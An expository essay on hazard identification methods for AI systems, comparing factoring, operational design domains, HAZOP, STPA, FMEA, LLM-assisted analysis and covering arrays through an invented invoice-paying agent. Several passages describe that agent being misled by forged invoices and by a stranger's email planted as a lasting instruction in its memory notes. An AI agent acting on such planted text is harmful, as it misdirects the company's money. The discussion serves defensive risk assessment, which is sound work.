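Assessors following the method are supposed to use a first impression of severity to choose the most critical paths to examine under a characteristic. This saves time, but it could lead them to dismiss a hazard too early, because they are estimating severity while still looking for hazards. The December invoices, for example, would have looked trivial at first. Assessors who leave such a hazard out of the analysis should at least record that they considered it.

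### Other ways to divide up a system

Wisakanto and colleagues chose one of many possible factorings. Khlaaf proposes another, based on a concept from automated driving called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system can work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in bad weather, so its makers have to state the roads and weather they designed it for.

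Khlaaf extends the concept to AI systems in general with five categories:

- the application, such as finance, law or human health;
- the users and other people involved, from the owner of the model to the people whose data it uses;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system or the interface through which a problem arises;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion;
- the assets at stake, including data, staff and money.

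Assessors first settle on one application and decide how much technical detail to go into. Then they go through all the categories and subcategories and consider what hazards might arise as these interact, including those that do not look risky. Khlaaf provides a form with a field for each category. Her sample entries include a skin cancer classifier that works poorly on darker skin because of its training data, and a worker who suffers distress from labelling hateful text. An entry for the unpaid wages might look like this:

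| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design |
| Hazard | The agent pays valid bills without regard to wages |
| Trigger | Two large bills arrive just before payday |
| Application | Finance and economics |
| Users and others | Human in the loop: friction |
| Vector | Interface: the connection to the payment tool |
| Protected characteristic | None |
| Assets | Money, staff |
| Potential effect | Employees receive their wages late |

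The entry "friction" comes from a list of nine roles that a person can play in an automated process, which Khlaaf takes from legal scholars. Other roles include "accountability" and "warm body". If the assessors had asked which of these roles the finance colleague plays when releasing large payments, they might have answered that the colleague corrects errors and slows payments down. They could then easily have asked what happens when nothing slows payments down, and would have found the payday hazard without imagining a more autonomous agent.

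The two methods also differ in where they begin. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use and considers it unproductive to begin by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular design of aircraft and have no single assessment for all types of vehicle. Wisakanto and colleagues begin more broadly and want to cover effects on society as a whole. Khlaaf's starting point is more convenient for the invoice company, which already knows what its agent is for. A developer who sells a model to thousands of customers cannot narrow the assessment so easily.

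Khlaaf's categories also have gaps. None deals directly with autonomy or memory, so assessors using them would have little reason to ask how the agent's notes change over time.

In 1981, the systems engineer Yacov Haimes proposed a more general approach called hierarchical holographic modelling, after holograms, which show an object from several sides. He argued that no single breakdown can describe a complex system adequately, so analysts should make several, which may overlap, each from a different point of view. They might divide the invoice agent's work by department, then by the path the money takes, and then by time. The division by time would include ordinary days, the end of the month and December. It would readily bring up both the wages and the provisional invoices, whereas none of the 61 characteristics concerns the calendar.

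The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed a stricter device, the morphological box. Its user picks a few dimensions of a problem, lists the possible values of each, and examines every combination that takes one value from each dimension. A small box for the invoice agent might have these dimensions:

- sender: supplier, fraudster or colleague;
- document: invoice, provisional invoice, reminder or credit note;
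- amount: under 5,000 euros, or 5,000 and over;
- time: an ordinary day, the week before payday or December.

That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. The assessors can strike out the ones that make no sense and go through the rest, which include a supplier's provisional invoice in December.

Complete coverage of the box can also mislead. If nobody thinks of time as a dimension, the box has 24 combinations. The assessors can examine all 24 and truthfully report that they covered the whole box, but they cannot tell from the box that a dimension is missing.

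### What a finished search bounds

Wisakanto and colleagues write that systematically covering the characteristics makes it possible to "bound and structure" the hazard space. The claim about structure is reasonable, but it is less clear what the method bounds.

The method limits the number of questions. If assessors ask about success and failure for each of the 32 capabilities, 5 areas of knowledge and 6 affordances, and about direct harm for each of the 18 impact domains, they ask 2 × (32 + 5 + 6) + 18 = 104 questions. In the quicker versions, they ask only about groups of these characteristics, which gives 2 × (5 + 1 + 1) + 3 = 17. In the version that the team recommends as standard, assessors consider the individual characteristics but make their assessment by group. A "complete" assessment could therefore rest on 17 answers or on 104, so readers need to know which version the assessors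 used.

The number of hazards has no such bound. The question about autonomy and success led to the hazard of unpaid wages, and another afternoon on it might have revealed three more hazards or none. Two teams could answer all 104 questions, correctly report that they had covered all 61 characteristics, and still produce registers with few entries in common.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because both set only a lower bound on what a system can do. The system may have capabilities that testers fail to bring out. The same reasoning applies to their own method, so a register of 30 hazards shows only that the agent has at least 30.

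Wisakanto and colleagues say that the framework cannot guarantee safety or completely address unknown unknowns, and PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* includes unknown unknowns among its weaknesses. They do expect the framework to help with the two mixed cells of the awareness matrix. Assessors can find unknown knowns, such as the December invoices, by filling in the gaps between specific findings about the system, and known unknowns by extrapolating from what people currently understand.

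A bounded set of questions is still useful to an auditor, who can pick one, such as how the agent's speed might cause harm, and check whether and how the assessors answered it. If a brainstormed list of hazards doesn't mention speed, the auditor can't tell whether anyone considered it.

### Whose blind spots?

A factoring can also carry the blind spots of the people who made it. They chose and named the 61 characteristics, and a team that uses the list will tend to look for hazards in the same places they did.

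If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice for 4,800 euros, the company suffers the harm. The taxonomy has no obvious place for this loss, because its impact domains are individuals, society and the biosphere. The assessors could enter it under the economic situation of the owner, but that heading would not have prompted them to think of it. The severity scale also fits the loss poorly, since one example at the lowest of its six levels is a scam that steals about 20 million dollars. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted a method for risks to society, and the domains and the scale both suit that purpose. A small company that used them unchanged could overlook losses like this one or struggle to rate them.

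Another gap in the taxonomy is AI welfare, which other lists of risks also tend to omit. None of the 18 impact characteristics is clearly about harm to an AI system itself. People disagree about whether such harm is possible, but assessors who rely on the taxonomy may never consider the question.

One reply is that Wisakanto and colleagues let the categories overlap on purpose, so that assessors can search more widely and study interactions. The overlap also gives assessors several chances to notice the same hazard. They could find the poisoned notes under autonomous data management, episodic knowledge, knowledge plasticity, access control or system cybersecurity. If they had a 30% chance of thinking of the notes under each of these five headings, and the chances were independent, they would find the hazard with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

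The chances of spotting a hazard under each question are not independent, because the same people answer all five. If nobody on the team knows that the agent keeps notes, the probability of spotting a hazard that depends on them is close to zero however many headings there are. Overlap protects well against lapses of attention, but much less against ignorance that the whole team shares. To correct that ignorance, the company needs different people or a better description of the system.

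Tracing in both directions is a stronger reply, because the assessors overlook a hazard only if they miss it from both ends. The taxonomy has no characteristic for the calendar, yet the assessors found the payday problem by working backwards from late wages. However, the same people wrote the impact domains and the rest of the taxonomy. The assessors would miss a hazard that starts from a missing characteristic and ends in a missing impact domain. Their knowledge of past harms can fill some of these gaps, but it will be weakest for harms without precedent.

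Both Wisakanto and colleagues and Khlaaf invite assessors to add to their lists. This helps only when somebody notices that an entry is missing, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that given categories can anchor people's thinking. Comparing two lists by different authors is a more dependable way to find missing entries. Khlaaf's list of assets includes money, and a company that compared it with the 18 impact characteristics would see within minutes that the characteristics had no place for the company's own losses. Because the comparison is quick, there is a fair case for making it before the long work of answering 104 questions.

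### The evidence so far

Support for the method comes mainly from argument and expert opinion. Wisakanto and colleagues asked specialists from established fields of risk assessment to review it in several rounds, and revised it in response. The reviewers particularly liked the way it breaks up complex scenarios, the explicit record of uncertainty and the tracing in both directions. They also thought that asking about both success and failure addressed a serious gap in current practice. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin, and for more guidance on individual characteristics.

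Such a review can show that experienced people find a method sensible, but not that teams using it find more hazards than teams that do not. The published account of the review does not report how many hazards were found with and without the method.

The paper also includes a table rating nine ways of assessing AI risk against nine criteria. Probabilistic risk assessment scores "high" on seven of them, including coverage of threats to society, and "low" on objectivity. The team made these ratings itself and its own method is among those rated, so they are better evidence of what the team values than of how the methods perform.

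The framework exists as a spreadsheet workbook. The paper covers version 0.9.1-alpha, which was then in initial user testing, and PRA for AI describes the workbook as under active development. Wisakanto and colleagues announced plans for case studies on different types of AI system. Unlike the invented invoice agent, these would show how the parts of the method work together on a real system.

They also leave some of the theory to two companion papers, which they list as forthcoming. *Evaluating the Societal Threat Landscape* is about the paths from AI systems to harm in society. *An Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards* is meant to explain how the team derived the characteristics, which matters for the argument about blind spots. The team says it worked from first principles, by asking what any AI system needs to perceive its environment, process information and act. The 2025 paper outlines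 this reasoning in only a few sentences, so a reader can't check why there are eight kinds of reasoning and only one characteristic for access to tools.

The workbook could eventually supply better evidence. Because every team fills in the same fields, researchers could give one system to several teams and compare their registers. Wisakanto and colleagues mention that the data could be used to study hazard coverage and consistency between assessors, if the assessors agree to share it.

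## Control loops, guide words and how the methods compare

Researchers have already given the same system to several teams and compared the results, but the teams used methods older than the workbook. Analysts using these methods go through a system's functions, commands or parts, whereas with factoring they would go through its characteristics. Most of the comparisons are in fields such as health care and transport, and only a few involve AI.

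### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes each thing the designers intended and uses a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to consider how the system could deviate from it. For a pipe that should carry coolant to a tank, "no" suggests a blockage and "reverse" suggests coolant flowing backwards. The team then works out the causes and consequences of each deviation that could cause trouble. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual team as five or six people from different disciplines, with a leader.

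A team has to interpret each guide word for the system it is studying. For the invoice agent, "reverse" applied to a payment might mean that money goes out when it should come in. That could happen if the agent mistakes a credit note for a bill and pays a supplier that owes the company money.

### Control loops

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback about what happened. It also has a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls.

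In the invoice company's diagram, the finance manager sets the agent's payment limit, and the agent sends payment orders to the bank. The bank returns confirmations and the account balance. The agent's process model includes its notes and the list of open orders.

For each control action, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous for the controller to fail to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies both methods to one of the agent's actions, "pay this invoice".

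| Method | Prompt | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | No | The agent never pays, and the supplier stops delivering |
| HAZOP | More | The agent reads "48,00" as 4,800 and overpays |
| HAZOP | Less | The agent deducts an expired discount, and the supplier charges a fee |
| HAZOP | Reverse | The agent pays a supplier that owes the company money |
| HAZOP | Other than | The agent pays a fraudster's account |
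| STPA | Missing | The agent never pays, and the supplier stops delivering |
| STPA | Given | The agent pays for an order that the company has cancelled |
| STPA | Mistimed | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the delivery |
| STPA | Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the lease has ended |

In the cancelled-order example, the amount and the account are correct, and the payment is wrong only because of something that happened elsewhere in the company. A HAZOP team might identify the same hazard under "other than", but that guide word is little help in finding it. These five words also don't cover timing, although many HAZOP teams add "early" and "late".

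Analysts using STPA then look for the causes of each dangerous action, often in the feedback. For example, a colleague may have cancelled the order by telephone without updating the list, so the agent's process model is out of date. Looking at feedback can also reveal new hazards. If the bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay the same bill again.

The questions apply to people as well as software. If the finance manager discovers a fraud on Friday but doesn't lower the payment limit until Monday, the agent can pay more forged invoices over the weekend.

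Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established hazard analysis techniques on the most advanced AI systems as "comparatively limited". *From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents PHASE, a guideline meant to make STPA easier to use on AI. The research team worked through three real cases and tried the guideline on students in a graduate course, then revised it. A pilot like this can show that newcomers can follow the steps, but it is weak evidence about how many hazards they overlook.

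### Failure modes and their scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Analysts ask how each one could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how people would detect it. They usually score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. With scales from 1 to 5, the number runs from 1 to 125.

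Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA does not suit AI. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail, but software fails because of its design, and only a design change will remove the fault. She adds that analysts who concentrate on parts will miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

Her point about random failure counts against the likelihood score more than against the rest of the method. The invoice company can usefully ask how the step "read the amount" might go wrong without knowing how often it will. The likelihood score is especially doubtful where attackers are involved. In an FMEA of a car's automatic braking system, Sulaman and colleagues consider an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. They score this 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, which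 multiply to 15 out of a possible 125, and they admit that the number can mislead. A likelihood of 1 is too low once an attacker has learned how to carry out the attack.

### Two workshops at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. One was HFMEA, a version of FMEA for health care. The other was the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a quicker method related to HAZOP. In SWIFT, facilitators go through each step of the work, asking questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

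Each workshop had five members of staff: three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Nobody attended both, and none of them had used such methods before. The same facilitators led the two workshops on the same day, and both groups used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six, including lunch. The two groups' lists of hazards, which the paper calls risks, overlapped as follows:

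| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

Only 28% of the SWIFT hazards and 22% of the HFMEA hazards had a full match. Both figures stay below half even with partial matches. Two researchers first judged the matches independently and agreed only moderately. They settled their differences by discussion, so other researchers might have got somewhat different numbers.

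The groups differed just as much over the most important hazards. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. Five of these had only partial matches on the SWIFT list, and seven, including losing track of patients who miss appointments, had no match. The SWIFT group chose three hazards as particularly important. Two of these were on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA group had not rated them as high risks.

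All five people in the SWIFT workshop nevertheless thought it had identified the most serious hazards, as did four of the five in the HFMEA workshop. Participants' confidence is evidently a poor guide to what they have missed.

Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with what the clinic already knew. Investigations of past incidents and observation of staff had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but this was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group did discuss how well patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had found to be central to safety. But the group dropped the subject because it did not fit the method's structure, and kept only a narrower entry about explaining new doses.

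The comparison with past incidents was informal, and the paper does not report how many of them either list would have covered. The test should also have been easy, since the clinic had already investigated these problems. Potts and colleagues blame much of the gap on the task diagram, which included only work under the clinic's control, while the most serious problems arose when patients moved between services. The invoice company could make the same mistake with a diagram that begins when an invoice arrives. The diagram would leave out the purchasing staff who cancel orders, and HAZOP and STPA teams that both relied on it could easily miss the same hazards.

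The lists may have differed more because of the people than because of the methods, since each workshop had its own group. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. Those groups also had few hazards in common, and they disagreed about how severe these were.

### Two analysts and one braking system

Several published comparisons favour STPA. In one, analysts applied it to a new air traffic procedure and identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had helped to develop STPA.

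The researchers made their own comparison of STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had applied STPA to the system for an earlier study. A colleague with long experience in industry then applied FMEA without looking at the earlier results. Both had the same description of the system and, by their own rough estimate, spent about the same time on the analysis.

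STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. The researchers matched 11 of the STPA hazards with 13 of the FMEA hazards. These counts differ because some entries on one list corresponded to two on the other. That leaves 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. The paper's summary gives 9 instead of 11 for STPA, apparently because it treats the 13 matches as one to one. The overlap was larger than at the clinic, perhaps because the analysts had a detailed description of a fairly simple machine.

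Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking unnecessarily, which follows naturally from asking whether a command is dangerous when given. Only the FMEA analyst thought of an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. He was also the only one to list a failure of the switch back to manual braking, which had a risk priority number of 80, the highest on his list.

Sulaman and colleagues sorted the hazards into types, such as software errors and component failures, and found no major difference between the methods. STPA gave more detail about causes, particularly late or missing signals. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, although it relies on the driver to heed a warning and lets the driver override the brakes.

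They conclude that the methods complemented each other, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) later described FMEA and STPA in similar terms. However, any two incomplete lists by different people will probably complement each other to some extent. Because each method had only one analyst, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

### An image generator

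Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to a machine-learning product that makes images from text. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or release such models. The lead researcher then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. The team looked at three stages of the product's life and counted failure modes for FMEA and unsafe control actions for STPA:

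| Stage | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the lists were not meant to be complete and the same person led all the analyses. That person could easily have carried an idea from one method to the other. The paper also does not report how many findings the methods shared.

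Both methods led to a hazard that the team had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages may also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the product may be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for.

STPA also revealed hazards in how teams work together. For instance, the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send their data-filtering instructions too late for the product team to use. Rismani and colleagues note that such problems seldom appear in the literature because companies usually keep them confidential. An assessor would therefore have trouble finding them from published lists of AI harms, but could find them fairly directly by drawing the teams as controllers.

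The researchers checked their results against published work, which already described some of the hazards. For the others, they had no evidence that the failures actually happen. They acknowledge that full validation is difficult because the analyses are meant to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

### Language models as hazard analysts

All these methods take experts' time, and researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems, such as Aegis and Co-Hazard Analysis, that start from a fixed list of a machine's functions. A fixed list is less useful for a household robot that accepts instructions in ordinary language, since people may ask it to do almost anything.

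Suppose somebody tells the robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. The ARGOS software picks out elements of the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their attributes in rules prepared by experts. According to the rules, a child moves unpredictably and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then identifies how the attributes of up to three elements could combine to cause harm. In this case, the robot may stop suddenly to avoid the child and spill the soup on the child. The attributes serve much the same purpose as characteristics in factoring.

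The researchers compared this with two simpler prompting methods. In the plain version, the language model received only the situation and a description of the robot. In the step-by-step version, it also had to identify what was physically vulnerable, imagine the robot's movements and predict the consequences. The researchers began with 48 situations and used two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o. A third model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the resulting scenarios. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems also scored a random sample of 108 scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which method had produced each one.

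| Criterion | Scorer and scenarios | Plain | Step by step | Attribute-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | Gemini, on DeepSeek's | 7.98 | 8.53 | 8.97 |
| | Gemini, on GPT-4o's | 7.99 | 8.08 | 9.06 |
| | People, on the sample | 6.97 | 7.34 | 7.94 |
| Rare or hidden risks | Gemini, on DeepSeek's | 6.73 | 6.57 | 8.21 |
| | Gemini, on GPT-4o's | 6.51 | 5.35 | 7.90 |
| | People, on the sample | 6.43 | 5.29 | 7.26 |
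| Use for writing safety requirements | Gemini, on DeepSeek's | 7.45 | 7.07 | 8.55 |
| | Gemini, on GPT-4o's | 7.22 | 6.03 | 8.27 |
| | People, on the sample | 6.49 | 5.46 | 7.34 |

The attribute-guided scenarios have the highest average in every row. Step-by-step prompting made scenarios more realistic than plain prompting did, but worse at revealing rare risks. The human reviewers found its output repetitive. In one case about delivering hot water, the output returned to the danger of slipping six times.

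Gemini's scores in the table are less reliable than they appear. On the sample that people also scored, Gemini rated step-by-step prompting above plain prompting for rare risks, by 6.66 to 6.24, while the people clearly preferred plain prompting. Gemini's scores were also about 1.5 points higher than theirs on average.

The human scores on rare risks varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.12 for attribute-guided prompting and 2.70 for plain prompting. If each method supplied 36 of the 108 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is roughly √(2.12²/36 + 2.70²/36) = 0.57. The difference is 0.83, so it could be due to chance. Attribute-guided prompting's advantage over step-by-step prompting is 1.97, more than three times its standard error, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

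The attribute-guided version also had rules written by experts, which the other two lacked. Some of its advantage may come from this knowledge, and a newer language model might need the rules less. Chen and colleagues think knowledge is what matters, because reasoning in steps did not help when the model lacked the relevant facts. Their example is a robot handling a rose near a balloon. Without the attribute "thorn", the system only told the robot to move slowly, which would not have protected the balloon.

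Another test, also scored by a language model, had a similar result. The system wrote safety requirements, and the plain version scored 7.38. Adding only passages from safety standards did not improve the score (7.28). Adding only attributes raised it to 7.85, and adding both raised it to 7.97.

All these scores rate the quality of individual scenarios. They don't measure how many hazards the system missed, because nobody compared its output with a record of accidents or a list made by human analysts. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to experts, which seems about right on this evidence.

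### More hazards or more important ones

The number of hazards found depends partly on how people write them down. At the clinic, the SWIFT group listed the hazard that a patient might not know about an invitation to an appointment. The HFMEA group recorded this as two hazards, one for patients coming from the hospital and one for those already in community care. An invoice company could likewise make its register longer by listing forged invoices separately for each supplier.

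A few hazards may also account for most of the risk. The review *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a SWIFT study that found 102 hazards in care around operations. By the study's estimate, the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total risk. A team that found only the hazards behind those 20 recommendations would score poorly on a count of hazards, even though it had found the ones that carry most of the estimated risk. But the total includes only the hazards found in the study, so the true share could be much lower.

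Ideally, researchers would score each method by the share of important hazards it finds, but that requires a full list of those hazards. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could draw up a comprehensive list as a benchmark. This would be better than counting hazards, although a team would get no credit for finding one missing from the benchmark. Researchers can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many hazards both missed.

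Past incidents are another possible benchmark, if the team does not know about them. The invoice company could withhold ten payment errors from the previous year, ask newcomers to analyse the agent, and count how many of the errors their register covers. The company would learn little about hazards without precedent, but a team that missed seven of the ten would have good reason to distrust its register.

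The comparisons so far are too small to show that any one method is best. They do support using more than one hazard list, preferably drawn up by different people, since each list contained serious hazards that another had missed. However, 49 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one method, and most of the 62 used FMEA.

The additional list may not need to come from a different method. Shebl's two groups used the same method and produced different lists, so the invoice company might gain as much by keeping its method and changing who takes part. It could invite a supplier's bookkeeper and someone from purchasing, and start the diagram with the order instead of the invoice.

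## Covering combinations of characteristics

Even a team with varied knowledge can overlook hazards that require several characteristics together if it examines them one at a time. A forged invoice costs the company money only if a stranger's document can reach the agent, the bank lets the agent pay an unfamiliar account, and nobody has to approve the payment. An assessor who raises the agent's autonomy and changes nothing else will notice this hazard only if the agent can already receive strangers' documents and pay unfamiliar accounts.

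### A matrix of pairs

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors examine characteristics in pairs as well. For each pair, assessors ask whether the two together open a new path to harm, make an existing risk larger, or change its nature. They can lay out the answers as a matrix. An invented one for four of the invoice agent's characteristics might look like this:

| | Bank access | Memory | Source of documents |
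|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | Money reaches a wrong account before anyone looks | One wrong note affects many payments | The agent acts on a stranger's request |
| **Bank access** | | An outdated note sends money to a supplier's old account | A forger can name an account abroad |
| **Memory** | | | A stranger's text becomes a lasting instruction |

The bottom-right cell is an example of a risk that changes in nature when the system has memory. A deceptive email that would otherwise affect only one payment can then affect payments for months.

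The full taxonomy of 61 characteristics has 61 × 60 / 2 = 1,830 pairs. Assessors who spent five minutes on each pair would need about 150 hours. They could save time by pairing the ten groups of characteristics instead, which gives 45 pairs, but each pair would be much vaguer.

Assessing all 35,990 possible sets of three characteristics would take about 3,000 hours at the same speed. But some hazards arise only when three characteristics combine. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers. It could plan sophisticated attacks that no two of these characteristics would make possible. For combinations of three or more, they advise assessors to catalogue threats that people already know of or can think up, rather than work through every combination.

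This advice is sensible, but a catalogue contains only combinations that somebody has thought of. Software testers have a method for including many others with little effort.

### Nine configurations instead of 81

Suppose the company is considering three levels for each of the four characteristics:

- autonomy: the agent only prepares payments, pays bills under 5,000 euros, or pays any amount;
- bank access: it can pay only accounts that the company has paid before, any account in the country, or any account in the world;
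- memory: it keeps no notes, keeps them for a day, or keeps them permanently;
- source of documents: invoices arrive through a portal where suppliers log in, from known email addresses, or through an open inbox.

That makes 3⁴ = 81 configurations. The characteristics form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 pairs of levels. The following nine configurations include all 54:

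| Row | Autonomy | Bank access | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares only | Known accounts | None | Portal |
| 2 | Prepares only | Domestic accounts | One day | Open inbox |
| 3 | Prepares only | All accounts | Permanent | Known addresses |
| 4 | Under 5,000 | Known accounts | One day | Known addresses |
| 5 | Under 5,000 | Domestic accounts | Permanent | Portal |
| 6 | Under 5,000 | All accounts | None | Open inbox |
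| 7 | Any amount | Known accounts | Permanent | Open inbox |
| 8 | Any amount | Domestic accounts | None | Known addresses |
| 9 | Any amount | All accounts | One day | Portal |

A reader can check this by picking one level from each of any two columns and finding a row that contains both. For example, "permanent" and "open inbox" appear together in row 7.

Such a table is called a covering array. In the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) define a covering array of strength t as a table in which every combination of levels of any t characteristics appears in at least one row. The table above has strength 2. It could not have fewer rows, because any two columns have nine combinations and each row holds only one. The mathematician Colbourn gives the general rule that an array of strength t for characteristics with v levels each needs at least vᵗ rows.

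A nine-row table works much less well for hazards that need three levels together. There are four ways to choose three characteristics and 27 combinations of levels for each, which makes 108 triples. Each row contains four triples, so the table includes only 36. If a hazard needs one particular triple, and all triples are equally likely, the table has a one-in-three chance of including that triple.

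Three hazards illustrate this:

- A forged invoice for 4,800 euros from an unfamiliar account can succeed in row 6, so a tester who tries one there may discover the problem.
- A forged invoice for 40,000 euros from an account abroad needs "any amount", "all accounts" and "open inbox", which never appear together.
- The poisoned notes need permanent memory, an open inbox and a bank that accepts unfamiliar accounts. Row 7 has the first two, but there the bank would refuse the payment. A tester who watched only the payments would see nothing wrong, although the false account number might already be in the notes.

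The current agent, which pays bills under 5,000 euros, keeps permanent notes and reads an open inbox, is not in the table either. The company should test that configuration too.

Assessors can add a row for any triple that worries them, such as one from a catalogue of known threats. A tenth row with "any amount", "all accounts", "permanent" and "open inbox" would cover both hazards that the nine rows miss and raise the number of triples covered from 36 to 39.

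Testing only the tenth row, which gives the agent the most freedom, would miss hazards that come from restrictions. An agent without notes may not recognise a reminder for an invoice it has already paid, and may pay it again. If the bank accepts only known accounts, a genuine supplier that changes banks may go unpaid.

### Larger tables

Covering arrays save more work as the number of characteristics grows:

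| | Four characteristics, three levels | Ten characteristics, four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 81 | 1,048,576 |
| Pairs of levels | 54 | 720 |
| Triples of levels | 108 | 7,680 |
| Lower bound on rows for all pairs | 9 | 16 |
| Lower bound on rows for all triples | 27 | 64 |

The number of rows needed is often higher than the lower bound, and NIST notes that the smallest possible number is generally unknown. For ten characteristics at four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests can include all 7,680 triples, whereas random selection would take over 900 tests. Random tests are less wasteful if including nearly all the triples is enough, since 151 of them would include about 1 − (63/64)¹⁵¹, or 91%.

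According to the guide, the number of rows in an array is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of characteristics, v is the number of levels each one has, and t is the number of characteristics in each combination to be covered. Adding characteristics therefore adds few rows. Moving from pairs to triples multiplies the number of rows by about v, which is a good reason not to use more levels than necessary.

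Assessors can also measure how many combinations their existing tests cover. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example with four on/off settings and four tests. The tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of setting values, and three more tests cover the other five. The invoice company could check its old test records the same way and might find that it had never tried, say, permanent notes together with an open inbox.

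### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing every pair is most useful if few failures need three or more conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that manages scientific data. They recorded how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each failure and compared the results with earlier studies. The 2010 guide brings together figures for six systems or types of system. The table gives the percentage of failures that need no more than the stated number of conditions:

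| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software, while the other errors arose naturally. No failure needed more than six conditions. But testing only pairs of conditions would have missed 30% of the failures in the web server and 38% in the network software.

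If no failure in a system needs more than t conditions to trigger it, testing all combinations of t conditions is almost as good as testing everything. On this basis, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but warns that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that nobody can know t in advance and recommended estimating it from the history of similar systems, but AI agents that pay invoices have very little history to draw on.

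The percentages may also be too favourable. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to appear in such records.

The numbers may be low because programmers write few parts of a program that depend on many conditions together, which would make failures that need many conditions rare. The 2010 guide describes 7,685 points in aircraft software where the program can take one of two paths or repeat a step. The outcome depends on a single variable at 74% of these points and on one or two at 94%.

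That explanation fits the software around an AI agent better than the model inside it. The bank's software either accepts a new account or refuses it. But the model's response to an invoice may depend on the layout, the wording, the supplier's name and everything in the model's notes, and no programmer wrote a separate rule for each. This gives some reason to expect that a few permissions are enough to make a hazard possible, but less reason to expect that a few features of a document determine whether it deceives the model.

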